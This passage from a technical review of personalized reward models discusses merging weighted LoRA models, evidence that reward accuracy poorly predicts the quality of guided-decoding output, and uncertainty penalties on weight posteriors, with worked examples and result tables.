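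Merging itself may also favour concentrated weights. Shen, Wu and colleagues base their theory on the assumption that, among all possible merges, the one using the user's true weights produces the responses with the highest expected reward for that user. They call this preference–merge correspondence. The weights that best describe a user are the best proportions for merging only if this assumption holds, and having accurate weights doesn't guarantee that it does.

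The way they merge models shows how the assumption could fail. Each specialized model stores its change to a parameter matrix as a product BA of two smaller matrices. The merge averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiplies the averages. For two models with proportions λ and 1 − λ, the result differs from the average of the two products by

λ(1 − λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂),

apart from a fixed scale. In an extreme case, A and B are both 1 in the first model and both −1 in the second. Each product is 1, but an equal merge multiplies 0 by 0, and the change that both models learned disappears. The discrepancy is largest at equal proportions and vanishes when one model has all the weight, so concentrated weights could give better merges even if they describe the user less well.

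A method that allows negative weights did better still. With 100 comparisons, personas preferred it to BPM 75.7% of the time on summaries, 84.4% on captions and 66.8% on stories. This method also averages the products exactly, so the negative weights may not explain all of its advantage.

Shen, Wu and colleagues also trained two language models directly on weighted rewards, using the weights BPM had learned for two radiology personas from 500 comparisons. The personas preferred these models to one trained with uniform weights 98.4% and 85.4% of the time. They preferred them to merged models with the same learned weights 59.1% (95% interval 36% to 77%) and 48.8% (42% to 56%) of the time. The learned weights therefore also helped in direct training, and merging seems to have lost little by comparison. Two personas are too few to show that merged and directly trained models perform similarly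 in general.

### Reward accuracy and the generated text

Most studies of personalized reward models report how often the model ranks two existing responses correctly. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether this accuracy predicts the quality of the text a system writes with the reward model's help. They used guided decoding, which adds the reward to the language model's score for each likely next token (a word or part of a word) and picks the token with the highest total.

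The first test checked whether the combined score still ranked people's preferred responses higher. Across methods, the combined score's accuracy was only weakly related to the reward model's accuracy. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit summaries and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. LoRe was an encouraging exception on the summaries. Its reward model was 82.6% accurate and its combined score was about 81% accurate, compared with 62% to 65% for the language models alone.

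For the second test, Rezk and colleagues used abstracts and titles that researchers had written for their own papers, so they could compare a generated title with the real one. The table shows results for a language model with 7 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and is scaled here from 0 to 100.

| Method | Reward accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization or reward | – | 45.5 |
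| Shared reward model | 85.0 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0 | 41.1 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Two reward models whose accuracies differed by 19 points produced equally good titles, and a more accurate version of LoRe produced worse titles than a less accurate version. Across all methods and model sizes, the rank correlation between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15. Putting similar examples of the user's preferences in the prompt worked best for language models with 3 billion parameters or more, but not for the smallest model.

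The researchers also showed that a system can appear to succeed when the reward model that guides its output also scores it. One shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although the guided titles had a slightly lower ROUGE-1 score of 45.2.

This is strong evidence against choosing a guided-decoding system by its reward accuracy alone. It is weaker evidence about best-of-N, because best-of-N scores finished responses. Guided decoding must score unfinished text, which a reward model trained on whole responses may do badly. The benchmark also has limits. The rejected titles come from other papers, so choosing correctly may depend on subject matter as well as the author's style, and a good title can share few words with the author's.

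### Penalizing responses when the weights are uncertain

A posterior over the weights gives each candidate response a range of possible rewards. A cautious system could score each response by its average reward minus a multiple of the reward's standard deviation, which lowers the ranking of responses that are good under some plausible weights and bad under others.

After the 7–3 split, the posterior for the weight on A has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Suppose one candidate scores 2.0 on A and −1.0 on B, and another scores 0.9 and 0.7.

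| Candidate | Average reward | Standard deviation | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 on A, −1.0 on B | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 on A, 0.7 on B | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The system returns the first candidate without the penalty and the second with it. The second is better for the user whose best weights are 0.57 and 0.43. But under the posterior, the first has about a 75% chance of being better, so using the penalty means accepting somewhat lower expected reward for safety.

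If the posterior is right and the goal is the highest average reward, the penalty can't help. The reward is linear in the weights, so the posterior mean already gives each response its correct expected reward, however uncertain the weights are. A penalty makes sense if a bad response harms the user more than a good one helps, or if the developer suspects that the prior or the model is wrong.

The penalty also depends on each component's zero point, which the user's comparisons can't determine. Subtracting 5 from every response's score on A leaves all the margins unchanged, but it changes the standard deviations in the example to 0.36 and 0.86, and the penalized system then ranks the first candidate higher. A developer can avoid this by measuring each candidate against a fixed reference response to the same prompt and penalizing uncertainty about the difference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison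 of uncertainty methods for reward models, likewise treats centring the rewards as essential when disagreement between heads is used to measure uncertainty.

Even a well-constructed penalty misses errors that the components share. If all the components overrate long responses equally, every plausible set of weights overrates them too, and the disagreement is zero. The penalty also misses any quality that no component measures.

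Direct evidence for penalties of this kind is limited. *RewardUQ* lists earlier studies that penalize or filter uncertain rewards, or choose cautiously among N candidates, but it tests only the uncertainty estimates, not the text that results from using them. No method was best in every case. Results depended on model size, training data and especially the starting model. Methods that keep the backbone fixed gave better estimates when they started from a reward model already trained on preferences.

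Zhang and He tested penalties in personalized selection, using the variance their reward model predicts. The table gives ROUGE scores for headlines with 30 candidates.

| Selection rule | ROUGE |
|---|---|
| Predicted score only | 0.179 |
| Minus half a standard deviation | 0.178 |
| Minus one standard deviation | 0.175 |
| Minus two standard deviations | 0.169 |
| Discard the 10% most uncertain, then use the score | 0.173 |
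| Discard the 30% most uncertain, then use the score | 0.168 |

Every form of caution lowered the score, and stronger caution lowered it more. The predicted variance measures how hard a response's score is to predict, not how much the score varies across plausible weights for the user, so a penalty based on a weight posterior could have a different effect. The experiment also measured average quality, which a cautious rule may have to lower to avoid the worst responses. A fairer test of such a penalty would report the quality of each user's worst responses as well as the average, and would use people whose tastes conflict with some of the components.
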